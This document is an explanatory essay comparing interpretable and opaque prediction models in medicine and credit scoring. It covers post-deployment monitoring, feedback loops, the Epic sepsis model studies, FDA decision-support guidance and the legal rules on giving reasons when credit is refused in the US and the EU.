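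Some monitors estimate current accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a lender makes 1,000 loans with a predicted risk of 5 per cent each, such a monitor estimates 50 defaults. If the true risk has doubled, there will be 100, but the estimate stays at 50 because it comes from the outdated model. Solozobov notes that these estimates tend to be too favourable just when the operator most needs accurate ones.

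Early signs can shorten the blind period. A lender can count missed first payments within weeks, although not everyone who misses one will default. Random audits help more than early signs when a person can establish the right answer straight away. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that software has classed as normal. Incident reports from staff would probably not be enough, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

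A random audit can reveal faults nobody thought to look for, because no monitor chooses the cases. But finding rare errors takes a large sample. If one decision in 1,000 is a serious error, a random sample of 300 decisions will contain none about 74 per cent of the time (0.999^300). An auditor who re-reads a loan file can also spot a wrong record but can't tell whether the applicant will lose her job next year.

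### Warnings that change the outcome

Outcomes can also mislead once people act on a model's predictions. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 hospital patients will develop dangerously low blood pressure unless someone intervenes. A model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of the expected cases:

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
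|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 160 | 20 of 160 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 840 | 20 of 840 |
| Apparent recall | 80% | 50% |
| Apparent precision | 50% | 12.5% |

The model is as accurate as before and has helped protect 60 patients, but its measured performance has fallen sharply. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a "victim of its own success". In simulations from *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), apparent recall was off by about 40 per cent and apparent precision by about 65 per cent when the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points. A hospital that relied on these figures might withdraw a useful model.

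Retraining on the new data could be worse, because the next model might learn that patients like those flagged are at low risk, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective. The developers of SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland, faced this problem with its fourth version. Family doctors could already see the third version's scores and may have acted on them, according to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*.

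A harmful model can look good for the same reason. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. It now gives radiotherapy only to those a model predicts will live longest, the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

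In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Under the old policy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months. Under the new policy, the first group's survival is unchanged, but only 20 of the second group survive. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more, even though 20 more people die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for the kind of policy change they study, that a model whose probabilities match the outcomes both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has not changed any outcomes.

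One reply is to withhold the score for a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) examines how large this group should be. If it is too small, the hospital can't update the model accurately, and if it is too large, many patients go without a score. The paper argues that not having such a group is often less ethical, because the alternatives lead to worse outcomes. Ansari and colleagues reply that withholding a tool that has become part of standard care may put patients at risk. A lender could do the equivalent by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse and accepting the extra defaults.

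Ansari and colleagues prefer to estimate what would have happened without the treatment. In the blood pressure example, 20 flagged patients deteriorated. A hospital that knows the treatment prevents three-quarters of cases can calculate that 80 would have deteriorated without it. If the hospital wrongly believes that the treatment prevents only half, it gets 40. Estimating the effect requires data on every factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and nobody can prove that the data include them all. The patients without a warning provide a simpler check. As long as the model affects care only through its warnings, the share of these patients who deteriorate stays at 20 in 840, however doctors treat the flagged patients.

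### Checking the monitor

A neural network that monitors another model is itself opaque and can fail unnoticed. A third network added to check the second can fail in the same way. Many operators have little evidence that even their first monitor works. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation, and most of those 45 were industry material such as vendors' websites. Another 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported tests in live use.

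The situation in medicine is no better. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the American regulator, the FDA, had a plan for post-deployment surveillance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published by the American standards institute NIST, draws on workshops with about 200 outside experts and on published research. It describes best practices and validated methods as still at an early stage.

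An operator can test a monitor with planted errors, but only for faults that someone has thought of. The operator can also keep the monitor simple, for example by using a rule that holds back any application whose credit history is longer than the applicant's adult life. Staff can read such a rule and see what it doesn't cover. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate filter like this makes it clear why a case was held back, but often detects fewer of the model's mistakes than a monitor that uses the model's own output. An operator can run both and have people audit random cases to estimate what the monitors miss. These audits remove the need for yet another monitor to check the first two, but only for mistakes the auditors can recognise.

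Someone then has to act on the alarms. In Naveed and colleagues' review, the most common difficulty, mentioned by 31 sources, was finding which part of a system had caused a problem. Thirty mentioned unclear responsibilities or missing skills. The title of an interview study of hospitals, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, refers to the same problem. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments define in advance when to investigate or suspend a tool, and how to return to an earlier version.

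An interpretable model can shorten the search for the cause of a failure. If defaults exceed a lender's predictions, an analyst with an additive model can compare the curve for each variable with recent repayments and see which one no longer fits. With an opaque model, she would have to compare error rates across groups of borrowers or use explanation methods that may give conflicting results. With either model, the fault may lie elsewhere, such as with a data supplier that has started reporting monthly instead of annual income.

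## The dispute in medicine

A hospital that buys a prediction tool has to decide what evidence would justify relying on it. Some philosophers and doctors would accept good results in tests and trials, even if nobody can understand how the model works. Others also want to understand how it works, because a test may miss a fault that nobody suspected.

### London's argument for accuracy first

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that medicine should judge models by their tested accuracy, and that a general demand for interpretability would harm patients. He points out that doctors often don't know why treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. Their own judgement can be just as opaque. A doctor adapting a trial's results to an older patient with several illnesses relies on experience she may be unable to put into words,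 and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently.

London adds that convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. A series of trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers stopped another trial early, in which they gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than the control group.

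A doctor may also learn less than she expects from reading a predictive model, because such models find associations, not causes. One model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. A doctor who knows this still doesn't know what the negative test indicates or how to keep the patient well. She might do harm if she mistook the association for a cause and acted on it.

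London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. He wants regulators to restrict each model to the tasks it has passed tests for, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Before deployment, researchers should compare the model with standard care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards.

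This argument conflicts with Rudin's less than it seems to, because Rudin's proposed rule applies only where an interpretable model is as accurate as the black box. The two positions conflict when the black box is more accurate, or when nobody has tried to build an interpretable model.

### Models compared with drugs

The comparison with drugs holds only in part, because a pill contains the same compound in every hospital, while a model's accuracy depends on the local patients, records and habits of staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that when outside researchers tested one widely used sepsis model, its AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A good trial of a model in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence that it will work in another than a good drug trial would be.

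Cinà and colleagues object that medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users have to control the ways the machines can fail. They also regard the lack of an explanation for some treatments as a gap researchers should try to close, not as a standard for new technology.

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the fact that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. London takes this as a sign that theories about mechanisms are unreliable. Cinà and colleagues reply that trials are slow and expensive, so researchers should hesitate to start many of them on tools whose workings nobody knows. If developers could see how models work, they could discard implausible ones before a trial. This would save money only if models that look implausible usually turn out to be bad, and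 London's examples of mistaken theories give reason to doubt that.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) use the drug comparison differently in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, but they can rely on the American regulator, the FDA, and on other experts who have examined the evidence. Doctors can rely on AI in the same way only if somebody has examined it. Babic and colleagues point out that the FDA had cleared most AI devices through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows, usually without a clinical trial, that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The comparison therefore describes how regulators could treat AI more than how they were treating it.

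### Would a trial have found the asthma problem?

Supporters of interpretable models point to the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, a fault its accuracy score could not reveal. London replies that the model correctly predicted who would die under standard care, which was all its data could support. The mistake would have been to use those predictions to decide who needed a hospital bed. If the data had included each patient's treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

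He is right about the cause, but someone still has to notice that the data don't fit the decision. In the pneumonia project, people noticed because a readable system had produced the asthma rule. The trial that London recommends might not have alerted them. In an invented example, researchers compare two groups of 1,000 pneumonia patients whom the model rates as low-risk. Doctors treat one group as usual, while the model sends the other group home:

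| | Deaths under usual care | Deaths when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 950 patients without asthma | 19 | 19 |
| 50 patients with asthma | 1 | 5 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 24 |

The model has caused four deaths. But even if it had no effect, two groups of this size would differ by four or more deaths over half the time, so the researchers would probably report no significant difference. Comparing only the patients with asthma would help a little, although a difference between one death and five could also be due to chance. A doctor who saw the asthma rule beforehand could have corrected it without sending anyone home.

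A large enough trial will detect overall harm even if every part of the model looks sensible. Reading the model can also make a trial more informative. Cinà and colleagues suggest using explanations to identify which variables to balance between the groups. In the pneumonia example, the researchers could have recruited more people with asthma.

### Where accuracy is at stake

London's warning about lost accuracy matters only where interpretable models are less accurate. Babic and colleagues accept Rudin's point that complex models may have little advantage on structured data, but they expect interpretable models to lose more accuracy on images and genetic sequences. Cinà and colleagues mention a readable stroke model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate machine-learning method.

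Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, argue that designers can make models of genetic data partly readable too. One of their examples predicts the size of a tumour from the activity of its genes. The method sorts the genes into pathways, groups that work together in the body, and measures how similar two patients are on each pathway. It then learns a weight for each of these comparisons:

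similarity = Σ β*ₘ* × similarity on pathway *m*

Pathways with a weight of zero drop out of the model. The resulting model was at least as accurate as a random forest and other methods while using far fewer genes. A biologist can see which pathways matter, but she can't tell from the weights which gene in a pathway raised a patient's prediction, or by how much. She could learn more from an additive model, but the pathway weights may be enough to suggest an experiment.

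### Objections to explaining single cases

Hospitals that want the accuracy of an opaque model could add an explanation layer. In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that such explanations are more useful for studying a model as a whole than for making decisions about one patient. A developer who looks at heat maps for thousands of X-rays might notice that many highlight a label in the corner, but a doctor with one X-ray can't see such a pattern. If the map highlights a kidney, she can't tell whether the network recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place, so she has to rely on intuition.

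Cinà and colleagues accept this for images but think health records are different, because each input has a clear meaning. A doctor who sees that a prediction rests mainly on a patient's weight and blood sugar can consider whether that makes sense. She can also reject a prediction that treats a worrying laboratory result as harmless. These checks depend on the explanation being faithful, which methods like SHAP don't guarantee. A wrong prediction can also come with sensible reasons. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (2026) that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

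Babic and colleagues say such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how a black box works. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that explanations can confuse an investigation after a mistake. Many systems combine several black boxes, so an investigator would have to piece together a series of partial explanations. If regulators required explanations, developers might avoid complex models because simple approximations fit them poorly.

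Babic and colleagues agree with Rudin up to this point, but she would replace the black box, while they would generally keep it, drop the requirement for an explanation and demand better clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They would also let people change the inputs and see how the output changes. Doctors and parents already use a decision aid this way when they discuss whether to resuscitate an extremely premature baby. Unlike a surrogate, such a test shows what the model itself does, though only for the changes people try.

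Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If a model is used to decide which patients get one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would choose an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules that people know in advance. This exception could apply more widely than it seems to, because the pneumonia models were meant to help decide who got a hospital bed, and any risk score can become a rationing tool when a ward is full.

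### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

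Each participant was meant to assess two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. About half the participants also saw heat maps of the areas that influenced the model. For the biased models, these maps clearly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023).

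| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven lost points, but that could be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for their effect ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They may have undone some of the harm, but probably not most of it. Ghassemi and colleagues were concerned that a doctor can't interpret a highlighted lung. Here the maps highlighted bones, which should have been an obvious warning, and many clinicians still followed the model.

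These figures also give a rough idea of how common biased predictions would have to be before a tool did more harm than good. Without heat maps, the break-even point is

2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 20 per cent of cases

With heat maps it is about 33 per cent, although both figures are uncertain. The participants were assessing written cases for a study, and may have been less careful than with their own patients. The study also tested only heat maps. A readable model would have shown explicitly that it predicted pneumonia for everyone over 80, and clinicians might have noticed that more easily. But in the experiment with New York flats, people who saw a model's weights corrected its mistakes less often, so this is not certain.

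### Newer studies with clinicians

Later research on heat maps is similarly discouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, which means that much of the more favourable evidence is weak.

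*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice. Anything that persuades people to follow correct advice makes them more accurate, including an explanation that has nothing to do with how the model works. To find out whether explanations help people decide when to trust a model, researchers also have to show them wrong advice, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

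Language models can give their reasons in ordinary sentences. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The physicians answered questions about risk and treatment, read advice from GPT-4 and could then revise their answers, which became more accurate. Because the study compared answers before and after the advice, it can't show whether GPT-4's reasons improved accuracy more than a bare recommendation would have.

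Developers also use language models to explain other models. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a random forest that predicts diabetes with a language model that looks up medical reference texts. The language model makes its own prediction and explains it. To avoid misleading the doctor, the system shows this explanation only when both models make the same prediction.

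In a first test, without clinicians, the random forest was right for 75 per cent of patients and the language model for 71 per cent, and they agreed on 82 per cent. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures imply that both were right for about 64 per cent of patients and both were wrong for about 18 per cent. So roughly 22 per cent of the explanations shown (18 / 82) supported a wrong prediction, only slightly below the random forest's overall error rate of 25 per cent. Even when the prediction is right, the explanation describes why the language model would make it, and the random forest may have made it on a different basis.

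### The Epic sepsis alert

The dispute over validation has a real test case in a tool from Epic Systems, whose software 56 per cent of American hospitals and health systems were using in 2021. In 2018 Epic released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on records from the University of Michigan's hospitals:

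| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 38,455, by 27,697 patients |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| AUC | 0.63 |
| Recall | 33% (843 of 2,552) |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Precision | 12% (843 of 6,971) |

Doctors had already recognised many of the cases that the model found. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

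Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores calculated after a clinician had acted.

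The model in this case was a logistic regression, one of the easiest kinds to read, though the case is often taken as a warning about complicated AI. It was opaque because Epic kept it proprietary. Its inputs included antibiotics, and a doctor who could read the model might have asked whether the score rose only after someone suspected an infection. That supports Rudin's objection to secrecy. But only a test on real patients could measure how much the model missed, as London would expect.

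Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are much harder to read, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the cut-off in each system so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they analysed:

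| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The last row counts patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before blood count results were available. The model can't give a reliable score without those results. If these patients are included, the model would have caught only about 42 per cent of cases at Michigan (0.6 × 0.7).

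On the same patients, the first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7 to 14 per cent, so the more complicated model was clearly better. The complexity may not be the reason, because Epic had also revised its method and all four systems had trained the new version on local data. The comparison didn't include a readable model with the same advantages.

The high AUCs also depend on easy cases. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training, but about two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home and rarely had sepsis. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, and also 0.75 when the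 researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common early step when doctors suspect sepsis.

Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives. They recommend that each hospital test it locally and plan how to handle false alarms. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan results.

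### The FDA's independent-review rule

American law gives developers a reason to make software reviewable. An act of Congress from 2016 excludes some decision software from the legal definition of a medical device, so it doesn't need the FDA's clearance. The software has to meet four criteria, three of which Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) quotes. In simplified form, the four are:

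- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or recommends what to do.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA explains how it applies these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it reissued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended patients and required data, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A doctor can learn from such a description how well a model has performed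 and still not know why it flagged her patient.

The new guidance is more permissive in some respects. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA has also removed most of the wording that automatically excluded software for urgent decisions. It now considers urgency and the degree of automation when it judges whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, according to the National Law Review. A sepsis alert would be a difficult case, because a nurse may have only minutes to respond.

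The rule doesn't ban black boxes, because a developer whose software fails the last criterion can still sell it as a device under the FDA's oversight. If the software passes, the clinician takes over part of the regulator's job. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that clinicians may not do this job well, even when a fault is visible. Their X-ray models would have been devices anyway because they analyse images, so to test the exemption directly, researchers would need to run a similar experiment with software that uses health records.

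### Software that prescribes without a doctor

The exemption covers software that advises a health professional. Software that acts without one needs a different check, and one option is to have a physician review its decisions less and less closely as its record grows. Suppose an AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, and a physician monitors it in three stages:

| Patients | What the physician does | What happens to a wrong prescription |
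|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | The physician can stop it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | The physician can correct it, perhaps after treatment has begun |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Often nobody notices |

Suppose also that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm it can do. This design would follow London's advice to restrict a model to a narrow task, and nobody would need to understand how the AI chooses.

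The first two stages are long enough to reveal common errors. If one prescription in 100 were wrong, there would be about a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 contained no error (0.99^100), but less than a 1 per cent chance that the first 500 contained none. An error that affects one prescription in 1,000 would probably not appear among the first 500, and a weekly sample might take months to find it.

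These calculations assume that the physician recognises every mistake. A physician who sees the AI's choice before making her own may be inclined to agree with it, as many clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did. The operator could reduce this risk by having her choose a treatment for some patients before she sees the AI's suggestion. The comparison would still measure only how often the AI and the physician agree. To learn whether patients do as well as after an ordinary visit, someone would have to check their skin several weeks later.

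## The dispute in credit scoring

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender that refuses someone credit to state the specific, principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. Lenders usually choose the reasons from a standard list of *reason codes*, such as "proportion of balances to credit limits too high". Supporters and critics of opaque credit models disagree about whether a lender can give its reasons honestly when it can't follow how its own model works.

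### Reasons from a scorecard

With a points scorecard, the lender can read the reasons from the points. In this invented example, an applicant needs 150 points and has 90:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| Card use | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 45 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 40 points short on her payment record, 15 on card use and 10 on length of credit history. Compared with all applicants, she is 40 points short on card use, 30 on her payment record and 15 on length of credit history. The commentary on Regulation B allows either comparison, so the lender may list either her payment record or her card use first.

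Even in a fully readable model, therefore, the main reason can depend on which comparison the lender uses. But whichever comparison that is, 40 more points for her payment record would raise her total by exactly 40, whatever else is in her file. She or a court can check that by hand from the scorecard.

### Reasons from an opaque model

A lender with an opaque model has no points to read, so it typically calculates Shapley values, which divide the gap between the applicant's risk and a baseline among the inputs. It can turn them into a refusal notice in four steps:

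1. Choose the people to compare her with, such as recently approved applicants.
2. Calculate how much each input contributes to the gap between her risk and theirs.
3. Group related inputs, such as the balances on several cards, under one reason code.
4. Send her the codes that raised her risk the most.

The first step can change which reasons the notice gives. In the earlier credit example, the lender refuses an applicant with high card use and a recent missed payment because her risk is 30 per cent. Compared with someone who has neither problem, the missed payment accounts for 16 points of her extra risk and card use for 12, so the notice would give both reasons. Compared with someone who also has high card use, whose risk is 6 per cent, the missed payment accounts for all 24 points. The notice would then give only the missed payment, although the applicant and the model are the same.

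That second notice omits card use, the only problem she can still fix, although fixing it would get her the loan.

Lenders can average over many approved applicants instead of choosing one. Suppose 60 per cent of them have neither problem, 30 per cent have only high card use and 10 per cent have only a missed payment. The missed payment then gets 0.6 × 16 + 0.3 × 24 = 16.8 points, and high card use gets 0.6 × 12 + 0.1 × 20 = 9.2 points. A lender whose approved customers were mostly heavy card users would get a different split from the same model.

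The ranking also depends on whether the lender groups related inputs. If five inputs about card balances contribute 4 points each and a missed payment contributes 12, the missed payment ranks first when the lender ranks each input separately. When the lender groups the card balance inputs, they rank first with 20 points.

Lenders can reply that Regulation B requires reasons for a refusal, not advice on how to get approved, and that scorecards also depend on the comparison. Both points are fair. But the points on a scorecard give the effect of a change, whereas removing the missed payment would lower her risk by 24, not by the 16 points assigned to it.

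### The law in December 2026

Two American agencies matter most here. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Several of the rules have changed recently:

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duty to give specific reasons for a refusal (US) | In force |
| CFPB circulars on refusals by algorithm | Withdrawn |
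| Regulation B's test for unequal effects on groups | Abolished, but a lawsuit is pending |
| Guidance on model risk for banks (US) | In effect since April, not enforceable |
| OCC framework for examining banks' use of AI | In effect since November, not enforceable |
| Colorado's AI law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Right to an explanation under EU data protection law | In force |
| EU AI Act's duties for credit scoring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |

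In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, this applied even to models too opaque for the lender to identify the reasons accurately. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

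The CFPB (2023) then said that lenders could tick a reason on its sample form only if it accurately described why the model had refused the applicant. For instance, if an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

The agency withdrew both circulars and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give specific reasons survived because it comes from the act and Regulation B. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) advises companies that government enforcement and private lawsuits will continue. But lenders no longer have an official statement that they must validate their explanations, and a court would have to decide for itself whether an unfaithful reason is "specific".

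In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. The most important one abolished the "effects test", under which a lender that didn't intend to discriminate could still be liable if a practice harmed one group more than others and the lender couldn't justify it. The amendment took effect on 21 July. Two fair-lending organisations and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, are challenging it in court, and the parties will exchange written arguments until January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

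This change affects the choice of model because lenders often have many equally accurate options, some of which would deny credit to fewer people from disadvantaged groups. The effects test gave lenders a legal reason to look for those models. The problem the test addressed remains, and PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending.

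### How bank examiners treat opaque models

Bank regulators care whether a model could lose the bank money as well as whether it treats applicants properly. From 2011, their main guidance on this was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced in April 2026. The revised guidance's principles include checking that a model is conceptually sound, comparing its predictions with outcomes and monitoring it in use. A bank can do the last two with a black box, but conceptual soundness is easier to judge if someone can read the model.

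The new guidance puts little pressure on banks. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that examiners won't criticise a bank for failing to comply, and the OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 document on how to examine credit-scoring models. The guidance's definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them but covers scorecards fitted to past loans, so the guidance still applies to banks that use readable statistical models. It doesn't apply to language models, because it excludes generative and agentic AI.

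The OCC addressed those systems on 4 November in a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may classify each use of AI by its possible consequences, how much the system may do by itself and how closely people oversee it, rather than by the technology's sophistication. Explainability is one of several further factors. Most of the suggested controls are external to the model, such as human approval before an action, live monitoring and plans for suspending a system.

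The framework acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. It isn't binding, but banks typically follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026). Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework doesn't address the risk that lenders will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI and independent audits of lending models (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The audits would add more, because Regulation B already provides for the explanation and an applicant can't tell whether the reason she received is true of the model.

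Colorado's law will instead require banks to disclose their use of AI, show a refused customer all the data the AI used and let her correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state has also adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A customer who finds a false entry will still, like OQ, be unable to tell whether it affected the decision unless she also gets the reasons for the refusal.

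### European rulings and the AI Act

In Europe, the CJEU ruled in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that a credit score counts as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Its later ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), about a refused phone contract, specified what the scored person can demand. The central requirement, quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), is that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person tell what it did with her data.

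The word "actually" should matter for surrogates like LIME, since they describe a procedure that nobody applied. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company can truthfully give such a counterfactual for a black box, so the ruling doesn't oblige lenders to use interpretable models. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

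SmarterArticles also mentions 2026 research that is sceptical of such explanations, including work by a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". This criticism is strongest where nobody can check an explanation, but a regulator with access to the model can test a counterfactual in seconds.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for companies that develop or use credit models. Leaseurope explains that the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it and interpret its output. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, where other EU law doesn't already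 provide one.

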